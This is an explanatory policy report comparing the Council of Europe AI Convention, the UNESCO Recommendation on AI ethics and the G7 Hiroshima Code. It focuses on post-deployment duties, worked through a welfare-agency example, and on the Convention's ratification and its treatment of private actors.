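# What international AI instruments require after deployment: the Council of Europe Convention, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Hiroshima Code

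## What are the three instruments, and what do they mean by an AI system's lifecycle?

Three international instruments set out to cover an AI system for its whole life, from the first plans to the final shutdown. The Council of Europe Convention is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. The UNESCO Recommendation comes from the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The Hiroshima Code is a voluntary code of conduct, which companies may adopt or ignore, from the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. Each instrument calls this span the "lifecycle" but gives the word a somewhat different meaning. They also differ in who wrote them, whom they address and what legal force they have, so it is risky to compare individual sentences out of context.

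### Who adopted them, and for whom

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024, and the Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024). *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* (CADE) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty specifically on AI governance and its relation to human rights. The Convention places its obligations on states and on the EU. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join, but it becomes a Party only when it ratifies. The Convention will bind its Parties once it enters into force, which had not happened by October 2026.

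Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped draft the treaty, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China, India or South Korea, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Japan and Canada signed in February 2025. France and Germany have not signed in their own names. Article 30 opens signature to Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that helped draft the treaty. Any other state, such as China, must wait until the treaty is in force and then receive an invitation, to which every Party must consent.

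The treaty applies states' existing obligations to AI. According to the explanatory report, its drafters did not intend it to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights. The legal scholar Stoyanova stresses in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that readers need to understand the treaty in this context, because it affected how the treaty deals with the use of AI by public authorities and by private actors.

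UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in Paris on 23 November 2021; 2022 is the year of the printed edition. According to UNESCO (2023), 193 member states adopted it by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. It addresses those states both as users and builders of AI and as the authorities that make the rules for others. It also offers ethical guidance to companies, universities and individuals. The General Conference recommends that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning norms that states or organisations adopt without a legal obligation to carry them out.

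China is a member of UNESCO, and the UNESCO Recommendation is the only one of the three texts it helped adopt. Euronews, in *إسرائيل ترحب بالخطوة.. الولايات المتحدة تعلن انسحابها من منظمة اليونسكو* (2025), reported that China had become UNESCO's largest financial contributor before the United States returned in 2023, and that the United States returned partly to counter Chinese influence. The United States, by contrast, was outside UNESCO in 2021 and followed the negotiations as an observer. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) names it as one of two non-member states present, alongside 102 member states. It rejoined in 2023 as the 194th member, then gave notice of withdrawal again in July 2025. TRT World, in *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*, reports that the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

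The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* dates from 30 October 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. The European Commission published it for a European audience the same day as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The governments of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States back it, together with the EU. The Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* describes the Code as one major part of a wider policy framework, which also includes guiding principles for all AI actors. The Code is addressed only to organisations that develop "advanced AI systems", its term for the most advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on) and generative systems, which are roughly what other texts call frontier models.

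The Hiroshima Code is the least formal of the three. It describes itself as voluntary guidance for organisations to follow while governments work out more lasting rules. The G7 promised monitoring tools, which later became a reporting framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies. China is not in the G7 and did not help write the text. But the Code is addressed to organisations and can be endorsed by those of any nationality, so a Chinese developer could adopt it without any decision by the Chinese government or the G7.

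None of the three instruments rests on an agreement between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The United States signed the Convention and co-wrote the Code. China joined in adopting the Recommendation when the United States had no vote. This matters for any plan to build stricter duties on one of these instruments, because each began without one of the two governments whose companies those duties would most affect.

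### Three definitions of the lifecycle

The Convention refers to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" in about a third of its 36 articles but never defines the phrase. Its explanatory report comes closest to a definition, with eight examples of such activities taken from OECD work. The UNESCO Recommendation includes its own definition in its main text, and the Code describes the lifecycle in a single sentence. The comparison below groups the three descriptions by rough stage.

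| Stage | Convention (explanatory report) | UNESCO Recommendation | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | Planning and design | Research, design | Design |
| Building | Data collection and processing; development, including fine-tuning | Development | Development |
| Checking | Testing, verification and validation | Validation | No separate stage |
| Supply | Supply, or making available for use | Trade, financing | No separate stage |
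| Putting into service | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Service | Operation and monitoring | Use, operation, maintenance, monitoring and evaluation | Use |
| End | Retirement | End-of-use, disassembly, termination | Not mentioned |

The explanatory report describes the list as deliberately open, because the relevant activities depend on the technology and will change. The list is meant to cover every activity from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved". The report adds that the activities need not happen in order. They often repeat, and the cycle may begin again when someone substantially changes the system or its intended use. Under this reading, a firm that buys a finished model and fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) is back in the development stage, even if the original developer finished its work a year earlier.

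The Council of Europe states at the start that the report is only an aid to understanding the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation of it. A government could therefore dispute this passage and argue for a shorter lifecycle, though it would have to reconcile that reading with the preamble, which refers to the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems. The treaty also does not cover every activity in the lifecycle, because Article 3 exempts most research on systems not yet made available for use.

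UNESCO's definition is the widest. Its life cycle runs "from research, design and development to deployment and use", and also includes activities missing from the Convention's list, such as "trade" and "financing". The Recommendation accordingly defines an "AI actor" as any person or organisation involved in at least one stage, which covers both a bank that funds a developer and an ordinary end-user. This breadth leaves it somewhat unclear who should do what, because a duty addressed to all AI actors falls on the programmer and the customer alike, with only a general statement that responsibility should correspond to each one's role.

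The Code asks organisations to follow its list of actions across the whole lifecycle, covering four stages "when and as applicable": design, development, deployment and use. It does not explain what each stage includes, and it lets each organisation judge which stages apply to it. It also does not mention retirement, so it gives a developer that withdraws a model no guidance on its obligations to businesses that depend on the model, or on what should happen to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

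### Development, deployment and use: an example

An imaginary company builds a model for writing software. From January to March it gathers data, trains the model and tests it. This is *development*. In April it lets its own engineers run the model on the company's code, with permission to change files. Outsiders can't reach the model yet, but it is already doing real work on real systems. This is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without a public release. In July the company sells access, and a hospital builds the model into its appointment system. *Deployment* means putting a system into real use, whoever does it. Here the hospital is the *deployer*, an organisation that takes a system somebody else developed and uses it in its own activities. A clerk who then asks the system to move forty appointments is *using* it, and use continues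 until the hospital switches the system off.

A rule tied only to training would apply to this model in March, before the engineers gave it access to the company's files and before the hospital connected it to patient records. The risks of these later uses come from what the model can access, where it is used and who is involved, and most of that is still unknown when training ends. Systems can also change while in use, and the Convention's definition of AI includes this possibility by referring to their varying "adaptiveness after deployment".

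This explains the interest in *post-deployment monitoring*, which means watching a system in use for failures, misuse and new risks. All three texts mention some kind of monitoring, but none uses the term "internal deployment". Their wording is hardest to apply to the April stage of the example. The explanatory report treats "making the systems available for use" and "deployment" as separate activities, but does not say whether a model that only the developer's staff can access counts as available.

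### How to weigh the verbs

Whether a provision is binding depends first on the instrument's legal form, and only then on its wording. Under paragraph 25 of the Recommendation, no process in the AI life cycle "shall exceed what is necessary" to achieve a legitimate aim. In a treaty, "shall" would create an obligation, but members apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so here it is a firmly worded recommendation. The Recommendation also has several "musts", for example that governments and companies must respect human rights instruments. Where a state is already bound by such an instrument, the obligation comes from that instrument, and UNESCO is reminding the state of it.

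The choice of verb in the Convention has legal consequences. The strongest wording is a plain "shall ensure", which makes the state responsible for the result. Under Article 15, where an AI system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights, each Party shall ensure that those people have effective procedural safeguards, in line with applicable law.

Much more often, a Party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to reach some end. This is also binding, but the word "maintain" lets a government rely on measures it already has. The Council of Europe explains that existing measures may serve as well as new ones, and that measures may include administrative steps, guidance and others without legal force. A state with good data protection and anti-discrimination law could therefore ratify the Convention and change little. This wording made agreement easier among very different legal systems,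 but it also makes it hard to tell from the text alone what ratification would change.

The wording is weaker still where measures need only "seek to ensure" something, as in Article 5 on democratic processes. A Party must then make an honest effort, but it does not break the treaty merely because the effort fails. Under Article 12, each Party "shall" take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems. This is a duty, but the Party has wide room to decide what it requires. The weakest phrases create no obligation. Under Article 13, each Party "is called upon" to enable supervised test environments, and under Article 25, the Parties "are encouraged" to strengthen their co-operation against risks.

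The Code uses weaker verbs. Its standard verb is "should": organisations should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment, but only "as and when appropriate". They "are encouraged to consider" rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In the passage on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models, organisations "commit", but only to "devote attention" to these risks in their testing, again as appropriate. The Code uses "must" only for states and their existing duties under human rights law.

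All three texts address whether people should know that they are dealing with a machine, and this subject shows how form and wording interact.

- Under the Convention, each Party "shall seek to ensure" that people are notified of this, "as appropriate for the context".
- The Recommendation says that member states "should ensure" that users can easily tell a living being from an AI system imitating one, and that they can refuse the interaction and ask for a human.
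- In the Code, organisations "are further encouraged" to use labels or disclaimers to this end, "where possible and appropriate".

UNESCO's sentence goes furthest, since only it includes a right to refuse, but governments can ignore it without breaking the law. The Convention requires less and qualifies the requirement twice, but a Party would owe that effort to the other Parties under international law. A developer that has endorsed the Code could omit the label and still say, with some justification, that it had considered one and found it inappropriate.

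## What must a state do under the Council of Europe Convention once an AI system is in use?

Public agencies and companies will encounter the Convention's duties mostly as national rules. The treaty fixes part of what those rules must achieve and leaves the rest to each Party.

A national welfare agency receives 200,000 benefit claims a year and is five months behind. It buys a language model from a private supplier to read each application and any attached letters, then score the claim for urgency. Caseworkers decide every claim themselves, starting with the highest scores. But a family with a low score may wait months for an answer, and nobody at the agency can easily tell whether the score was right.

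The agency is a public authority, so a Party must apply the whole Convention to it. Companies acting on their own account come under a looser rule. The Council of Europe's explanatory report, which is only a guide to the treaty, extends the full requirement to public procurement and to private firms working under contract to a public body. On that reading, the Convention covers the agency's purchase and the supplier's work for it, as well as the daily ranking.

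### How much a state has to do

Article 1(2) requires a Party's measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (adopted text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). A spelling checker in the agency's offices needs little or nothing, while a model that affects when poor households get their money needs more. The Convention has no list of high-risk uses and no classes of risk, so two governments could treat the same ranking model quite differently, both in good faith.

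The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives some guidance. Each Party should start by assessing the risks in context, including imbalances of power. The distribution of welfare benefits is first on the report's list of uses to consider, so a government that called benefit ranking harmless would need to justify that view. Yet the report also lets Parties weigh competing interests, including their own national agenda for AI, without indicating which should take priority.

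Parties have just as wide a choice of means. One Party might pass a law that makes agencies register such models and pay for independent audits. Another might take the much cheaper step of sending its agencies a circular reminding them that data protection and equality law apply to software too. Both count as measures under the treaty.

Article 4 limits this freedom by requiring each Party to have measures ensuring that activities in the AI lifecycle are consistent with its human rights obligations. The explanatory report calls this an "obligation of result", meaning that the state may choose its methods provided that the outcome conforms. If the ranking in fact discriminates against disabled claimants, the government cannot defend itself by producing the circular. Every Party, including one that relies on existing law, must also review its current rules and check that they still work for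 AI. But the Convention does not create a duty to pay benefits promptly where a state has not already accepted one.

Article 5, on democratic institutions and the rule of law, matters less to a welfare office. It would become relevant if the agency also used the model to sort appeals and those that looked weakest never reached a tribunal, because Parties must seek to protect access to justice from AI. The explanatory report recommends considering the risks carefully before using AI in such settings.

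### The principles in Articles 6 to 13

The drafters deliberately worded these principles in general terms, and Article 6 lets each Party carry them out in a way that suits its own legal system. The principles of transparency, oversight, accountability and reliability matter most once a system is running.

Article 8 requires measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that fit the context. The explanatory report suggests that an explanation could list the factors the system considers. Such a list would be complete for a points formula, but not for a language model. An agency that uses a language model to score claims can list what it told the model to look for, but it cannot be sure whether a phrase in a claimant's letter, or her spelling, affected the score. The drafters acknowledged that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached an output, so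 they call transparency a question of degree and let Parties balance it against privacy, trade secrets and national security. The supplier may well refuse to explain how it trained the model, and Article 8 does not settle whether the agency should have required that explanation in the contract.

Article 8 also covers oversight, which means monitoring and steering by people and institutions. The report's examples include audits, certification and equality bodies, and it mentions whistleblower protection as one option. In this part of the report, Parties are only "encouraged" to provide for human oversight, although the version under Article 15 is firmer.

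Under Article 9, each Party must have measures to ensure accountability for adverse impacts. Suppose the model gives low scores to letters written in broken English or French, and immigrant families wait longer as a result. The supplier may blame the agency's instructions, the agency may blame the model, and both may point out that a caseworker made the final decision. According to the explanatory report, there must be a way to trace the harm to particular people or organisations and hold them responsible. A Party may do this through civil, criminal or administrative law. The treaty does not divide liability between buyer and supplier.

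Article 10, on equality, also applies to this example. The explanatory report notes that bias can enter a system after deployment as well as through its training data, and that people may place "unjustified trust in machines". In the welfare office, a caseworker who opens a file from the bottom of the list may already expect a weak claim, even though the score measured urgency, not merit. Under Article 11, privacy rights and personal data also need protection throughout, which matters here because the letters contain medical and family details.

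Article 12, on reliability, is less strict, since its measures "could include" quality and security requirements throughout the lifecycle. The explanatory report mentions accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the detail to technical standards and assurance schemes. No article sets a maximum error rate, so a model that misclassified one in ten urgent claims would not by itself breach the Convention.

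The supervised test environments in Article 13 are optional but would be a sensible way to start. The national data protection authority could supervise a trial in which the model ranks last year's closed claims, and compare the ranking with what caseworkers later learned about each household. The explanatory report argues that such trials reveal problems before wide deployment, and that developers can deal with some risks only at the design stage.

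### Article 16 before the first claim

Article 16 contains the Convention's most detailed duties on risk, and their wording became firmer late in the drafting. The *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe Committee of Ministers, 2024) introduced the seven requirements in paragraph 2 with "should". The adopted text omits that word, so the requirements now depend on the "shall" at the start of the sentence. A Party whose measures included no monitoring would therefore breach the treaty, whereas under the draft it could have argued that monitoring was only recommended.

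Paragraph 1 requires each Party to have measures for the "identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks" from AI systems, taking into account the principles just described. It does not specify who should carry out the assessment. The Council of Europe explains that a Party may sort systems into risk categories through regulation, require the responsible organisations to assess their own systems, or do both. A Party may also require organisations to carry out these assessments only for certain categories of system. Whether the welfare agency has to write an assessment of its own model therefore depends on national law.

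Where national law does require one, Article 16(2) shapes its content:

- It must take account of the context and intended use. A general study of the language model is too little, because the risk comes from ranking benefit claims.
- It must take account of how severe and how probable the harm could be. The explanatory report adds duration and reversibility, which matter to a family that loses its home while it waits.
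- It must consider the views of those whose rights are at stake, "where appropriate". The agency could ask claimants' groups and outside technical experts, but a Party could also decide that a quick internal project did not call for it.

The report also allows assessors to consider the expected benefits to society. The agency would surely argue that a five-month backlog harms people too. That argument has some force, since the present queue handles cases in order of arrival, which also makes urgent cases wait.

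Under Article 16(2)(g), a Party's measures must require testing, where appropriate, before anyone makes a system "available for first use". It is unclear whose first use this means. The supplier may have tested the model before releasing it to customers a year earlier, and could argue that this was enough. But those tests would not show how the model ranks letters from people in debt. The duty to consider context and intended use and the article's overall purpose both support a second round of tests at the agency, but the text doesn't explicitly require one. The explanatory report mentions that testing may include access for independent auditors, but this is also optional.

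### Article 16 once the model is running

A risk assessment may become wrong within months. For example, Parliament might change the rules on housing benefit, or advice centres might notice that the word "eviction" raises the system's score and tell everyone to use it. Article 16(2)(d) addresses this by requiring that risk measures apply "iteratively" throughout the lifecycle. The Council of Europe describes the first assessment as only one step in a much longer process and tells assessors to watch for changing conditions in the real world. Neither text sets an interval for reviews, so a Party could require one every six months, or only after a complaint.

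Article 16(2)(e) requires monitoring for risks and adverse impacts. This is the clearest post-deployment duty in the treaty, but it doesn't specify a method, and in the welfare case the method determines whether the agency finds its worst mistakes. Caseworkers see highly ranked files at once and the others months later, so the worst mistakes, urgent files ranked too low, stay hidden longest. To find them, the agency would have to open a random sample of low-ranked files every week and check how urgent they really were. A monthly report on processing times would also count as monitoring, but it would not reveal these mistakes.

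Article 16(2)(f) requires the measures to include records of the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and the approach to managing them. The explanatory report says the responsible actors should update these records regularly, and suggests reporting adverse impacts publicly where appropriate. The Convention sets no deadline for telling a regulator about a serious failure.

Article 16(2)(g) requires testing, where appropriate, when a system is "significantly modified", but the treaty does not define the phrase. Suppose the supplier replaces the agency's model with a newer version, and several thousand claims move up or down the list. The supplier may regard the update as routine because the new version does better on general tests, while the agency has a strong reason to treat it as significant because the order of claims has changed. To avoid this dispute, a Party could require suppliers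 to announce every update in advance and to let the agency keep using the old version until it has finished testing.

A change of purpose is harder to bring under the Convention. In the second year, the agency starts using the same scores to choose claimants for fraud checks. The software is unchanged, so the rule on modified systems may not apply, even though a low or high score now has quite different consequences. The better argument relies on the duty to repeat assessments and consider the intended use. The explanatory report supports this argument because it recognizes that a substantial change in intended use may restart the lifecycle.

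When monitoring reveals harm, Article 16(3) requires measures that "seek to ensure" an adequate response. If the sample shows that claimants who write through an interpreter wait six weeks longer than others in equal need, the agency might correct the instructions, raise the affected claims by hand or switch the model off. The paragraph sets no test of adequacy and does not require anyone to suspend the system in the meantime. It also uses the weaker verb "should" for documenting the harm and the response and for feeding them back into the risk measures.

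### HUDERIA, the Council's method for assessments

The Council of Europe has published guidance, called HUDERIA, for anyone who has to make such an assessment. It covers risk and impact assessment from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines a general methodology, which the Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, with a first set of detailed questions and examples, which it approved in February 2026.

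The method has four parts, and users may change their order or leave some out. It usually starts with an analysis of the system's context, including its purpose, its data and the people it could affect. This part ends in a triage, where assessors can stop if harm is unlikely or insignificant. In the second part, assessors gather the views of those people. In the third, they examine each possible harm more closely, and in the fourth they plan what to do about it.

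Four variables describe each harm. For the welfare agency they might look like this:

| Variable | Meaning | In the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm is | A household cannot pay its rent |
| Scope | How many people it affects, and for how long | A large share of low-income claimants, every year |
| Reversibility | How far they can return to their earlier position | Back payments restore the money but not a lost home |
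| Probability | How likely the harm is | Unknown until someone checks low-ranked files |

The row on scope follows an example in the methodology, in which people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. HUDERIA has no formula for combining the four variables. It lets the authorities or, where applicable, the project team choose between a numerical score, a matrix and plain judgement. This makes the method adaptable, but it may also leave much of the judgement to people who want the project to go ahead.

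Its most useful feature may be a set of "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. The agency would have to ask whether existing methods, such as adding staff or using a simple rule that puts homeless applicants first, could do the job better. It would also have to ask whether it has the people and money to control the risks, and how someone might misuse the system. The Convention has no equally direct question for a buyer.

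HUDERIA ranks responses to harm in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore, compensate. The agency could avoid some errors by keeping free-text letters out of the score, and mitigate others through the weekly sample. If a family has already waited too long, the agency could restore the family's position by paying the arrears and covering the cost of the delay, with compensation as the last resort. The methodology calls for review at each phase until the system is retired. It also covers the fraud checks more clearly than the treaty does, since it tells users to update or repeat the assessment when a system gets a new purpose.

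Parties do not have to use HUDERIA. The Council of Europe states that it has no legal effect, sets no minimum standards and is not meant as an aid to interpreting the Convention. A claimant therefore could not prove a breach by showing that the agency had skipped the zero questions, and a Party could not prove compliance by producing a completed HUDERIA file.

The guidance is also unfinished. Responsibility for it has passed to the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which began work in January 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, CDNET also looks after the Convention until the treaty's own conference exists. At its first meeting, in April 2026, the committee sent the draft on consulting affected people back for revision and ordered a draft on who is responsible for what during an AI project. The Council of Europe's *Draft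 Meeting Report* (2026) records that the committee also set up a working group on procurement guidelines and postponed the assessment templates. The committee aimed to have the text on responsibilities ready for adoption at its next plenary, which the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists for 21–23 October 2026. A welfare agency that bought its model in the summer of 2026 could therefore use the risk questions, but had no finished HUDERIA guidance on what to put in the contract.

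### What a claimant can demand

Article 15(2) requires notifying people that they are dealing with a machine, but it covers only those who interact with an AI system. The Council of Europe says that a chatbot on a government website would probably trigger this duty. If an agency had used one to take a woman's application, it should normally have told her so. The duty does not apply when the agency uses a model to rank claims out of her sight. She may have waited four months and want to know why, but she has never dealt with the model and may not know that it exists.

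Her better route is Article 14, on remedies. Each Party must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from activities in the AI lifecycle, but only to the extent that its international obligations already require them and in a way that is consistent with its own legal system. To support this, paragraph 2 requires measures on information and a real possibility of complaining to the competent authorities. Some of these duties, and the procedural safeguards in Article 15(1), apply only above certain thresholds.

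| Wording | What depends on it | How the agency might argue that it does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| "potential to significantly affect human rights" (Article 14(2)(a)) | Records about the system and its use, and access to them for authorised bodies | The model only puts files in order |
| "made or substantially informed" (Article 14(2)(b)) | Enough information for her to contest a decision | The caseworker decides on the evidence and ignores the score |
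| "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights" (Article 15(1)) | Effective procedural safeguards | She will get any money owed to her in the end |

According to the explanatory report, the Parties judge whether a system has a significant effect and what "substantially informed" means, in line with their human rights law. The agency's first argument looks weak, because the date of payment can matter as much as the amount to someone without savings. One of HUDERIA's examples also describes people in a vulnerable position as "significantly impacted" by tools that determine access to benefits. The example has no legal weight, but it shows how the Council's experts viewed this kind of system.

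The second argument is stronger. If the caseworker really decides on the evidence alone, the model has influenced the timing of her decision but not its content. A government could hold that the decision was not "substantially informed" by the model and that she has no claim to an explanation of it. She could answer that the model itself made a decision by putting her file at the bottom. Article 14(2)(b) also refers to contesting "the use of the system itself", which would fit her complaint well, but only "where relevant and appropriate".

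Even where the information duty applies, Article 14 requires the agency to tell affected people about the system only "where appropriate and applicable". The report's comments on Article 8 go further, stating that transparency should include informing people about the types and level of automation behind important decisions. To follow this, a Party would include a sentence about the ranking in every letter that acknowledges a claim.

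If her case meets the threshold in Article 15(1), the Party must ensure that effective safeguards are available to her under the law that already applies. Paragraph 103 of the explanatory report gives human oversight as an example of such a safeguard when a system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. A person could review the decision before or after it takes effect, and would need the competence, training and authority to do so. A junior clerk who is not allowed to move a file up the list would lack that authority.

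The same paragraph also says that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that the system should respond to its human operator. This is easy for a model that only produces scores. It matters more if the agency later gives the model access to its case files so that it can request missing documents or close abandoned claims. The agency would then have to set the model's permissions in software that the model cannot change, so that it could not, for example, close a claim without a caseworker's approval. An instruction in the prompt would not be enough, since a model may fail to follow it. Such limits resemble the controls discussed for frontier models. But the passage on constraints is in the explanatory report and uses "should", while Article 15 itself mentions neither built-in constraints nor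 human oversight. A Party that ignored paragraph 103 could still argue that it had provided effective safeguards by other means.

### Who supervises the agency

The claimant also needs somewhere to take her complaint. Article 26 obliges each Party to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention. The wording is firm for this treaty, since each Party "shall ensure" that these mechanisms operate independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A data protection authority with two lawyers and no technical staff would struggle to meet that standard.

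The Party may choose existing bodies, and the Council of Europe clearly expects many Parties to do so. In the welfare case, the data protection authority, the equality body and the ombudsman might share responsibility, and the Party would then have to help them co-operate where practicable. The explanatory report also accepts supervisors within government, as long as they keep enough distance from those they supervise. A unit that reports to the head of the welfare agency would probably not qualify, but one in another ministry might.

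Article 26 requires oversight authorities to have the "necessary powers" but does not list them. An authority that can enter the agency, read the records and stop the ranking would satisfy the article, but a government might claim that one that can only publish recommendations does too. This difference matters more to the woman in the queue than most of the principles do, because a recommendation may arrive long after her rent is due.

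### Bans and withdrawal

Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government might, for example, come to think that no agency should rank benefit claims in this way. The duty applies to uses of AI rather than to models as such, and it requires only an assessment, not a ban. Each Party also decides for itself what is incompatible, so a government that sees nothing wrong with the ranking does not have to assess it under Article 16(4).

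The Council of Europe reserves bans for unacceptable risks and advises Parties to consider first whether milder measures would be enough. It also recommends public consultation and a review procedure so that a government can lift a ban once the risk has fallen. For example, a Party could suspend ranking by language models for a year, let the agency go back to handling claims in order of arrival, and allow the models again if tests showed that they treated claimants fairly.

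More probably, the agency retires the model because the backlog has gone or the contract has become too expensive. Retirement is part of the lifecycle, so the Convention's general duties still apply, but none of its operative articles describes what a proper shutdown involves. People harmed by the ranking keep whatever remedies the Party provides, but they may need the old scores, the instructions and the version history to use them. The supplier may hold some of this material and no longer have a reason to keep it. The agency may also face pressure under data protection law to delete claimants' letters. The Convention sets no retention period, so unless national law or the contract does, the evidence may be gone by the time a claimant appeals.

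## Whom does the Convention bind, what does it leave out, and who checks?

The Convention is not yet in force, so welfare agencies have no obligations to claimants under it. Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had already consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

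The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including three member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. If four such signatories ratified in November 2026, the treaty would bind them and the EU from 1 March 2027. No signatory had ratified by November 2025, although some accounts say the treaty entered into force then.

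### What a signature is worth

Albania, the latest of the 21 signatories, signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories are the EU, 15 of the Council's 46 member states and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed in its own name, probably because of EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) points out that only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules, and argues that the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, already covers most of the Convention's subject matter. The three ratifications still needed from Council members will therefore probably have to come from states outside the EU, such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

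Under general treaty law, a signatory does not have to carry out a treaty while it decides whether to ratify, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The United Kingdom, for example, need not yet appoint a supervisor or offer anyone a remedy under the Convention, and it may decide never to ratify. North Macedonia signed on 8 May 2026, and the news site Meta.mk reported that the government still had to analyse what ratification would involve and bring national law into line. Its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom the treaty gives states to fit its measures to their own legal systems.

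The Convention allows only one reservation, and only federal states can make it. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federal state may limit its obligations to what its constitutional division of powers permits, as long as it applies the treaty to its central government. It must then pass the relevant provisions on to its states or provinces with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. In the United States, state governments run many benefit programmes and most policing is local. If the country ratified with this reservation, a benefits office in Ohio could therefore be encouraged to follow the Convention but not bound by it. No signatory has made the reservation so far, but a federal state could still do so when it ratifies.

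### Public authorities and other private actors

The Convention fully covers the welfare agency and its supplier because Article 3(1) applies to public authorities and private actors acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose, but it can choose how.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines a public authority broadly, to include any public-law body, from a supranational institution to a municipality, and any private person who exercises official powers. A city council that uses AI to assign school places therefore comes fully under the Convention, as does a company that runs a prison under a government contract. Stoyanova explains that this matches general international law, under which a state is responsible for the acts of bodies it empowers or directs. She warns that phrases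 such as "acting on behalf" are open to dispute because lawyers disagree about what counts as a public function. A mostly state-funded private school that uses AI to decide which pupils to expel, for example, would be hard to classify.

A private bank that uses a model to score loan applicants does not act for the state, so each Party can choose how to cover such companies. It can either apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to them or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all the duties on rights, remedies and risk management. The Party must declare its choice to the Council of Europe's Secretary General when it signs or ratifies.

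A Party that applies the chapters in full needs measures for banks on matters such as monitoring, records and complaints. A Party that chooses "other appropriate measures" could also pass a law, or it could use a circular from the banking supervisor or a code that banks may join. The explanatory report expressly accepts administrative and voluntary measures, though it adds that a Party must do more than acknowledge the risks. Under either option, a Party may not use the Convention to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

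Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and the treaty's wording supports her view. Most duties in Chapters II to VI are duties to "adopt or maintain measures", so a Party that promises to apply them to companies may also rely on guidance and existing law. The options should still differ somewhat, because a Party that has promised full application must be able to say how it deals with each article, including how a rejected loan applicant can complain. If it relies on other measures instead, it can choose the risks it thinks most pressing and leave the complaints procedure as it is.

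### The declarations of Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Only three signatories have declared how they will apply the Council of Europe Convention to private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway did so when it signed in September 2024. It undertakes to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, without limiting this to any stage of the lifecycle or any particular law. For a bank in Oslo, the national measures would have to cover the scoring model from design to retirement. Norway has not yet ratified the Convention, so its declaration is still a statement of intent.

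Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025 but did not name any, and its declaration mostly repeats the treaty's wording. A bank in Kyiv cannot tell from it whether to expect a law, a voluntary code or nothing new. The declaration is arguably incomplete, because Article 3 requires a Party to "specify" how it intends to meet its obligation, but the article also allows "other appropriate measures" as an answer and does not require a list. Ukraine added that the Convention will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control of it.

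The EU's declaration of May 2026 is the only one from a signatory that has ratified. The EU undertakes to use the AI Act to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It adds that other EU law may contribute. The declaration would cover an American company that sells a scoring model to a bank in Frankfurt, even if the United States never ratified.

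Unlike Norway's declaration, the EU's text lists particular activities, and design, development, testing and retirement are not among them. The AI Act makes this omission less important, because developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements that affect design before they sell those systems. Coverage is less certain for systems that a company builds only for itself. The European Commission's 2025 memorandum had described the declaration as covering "putting into service", which under the AI Act includes supplying a system for one's own use, but the final declaration has "making available" instead. A company whose own staff run its model is probably still "using" it, though the company could contest this.

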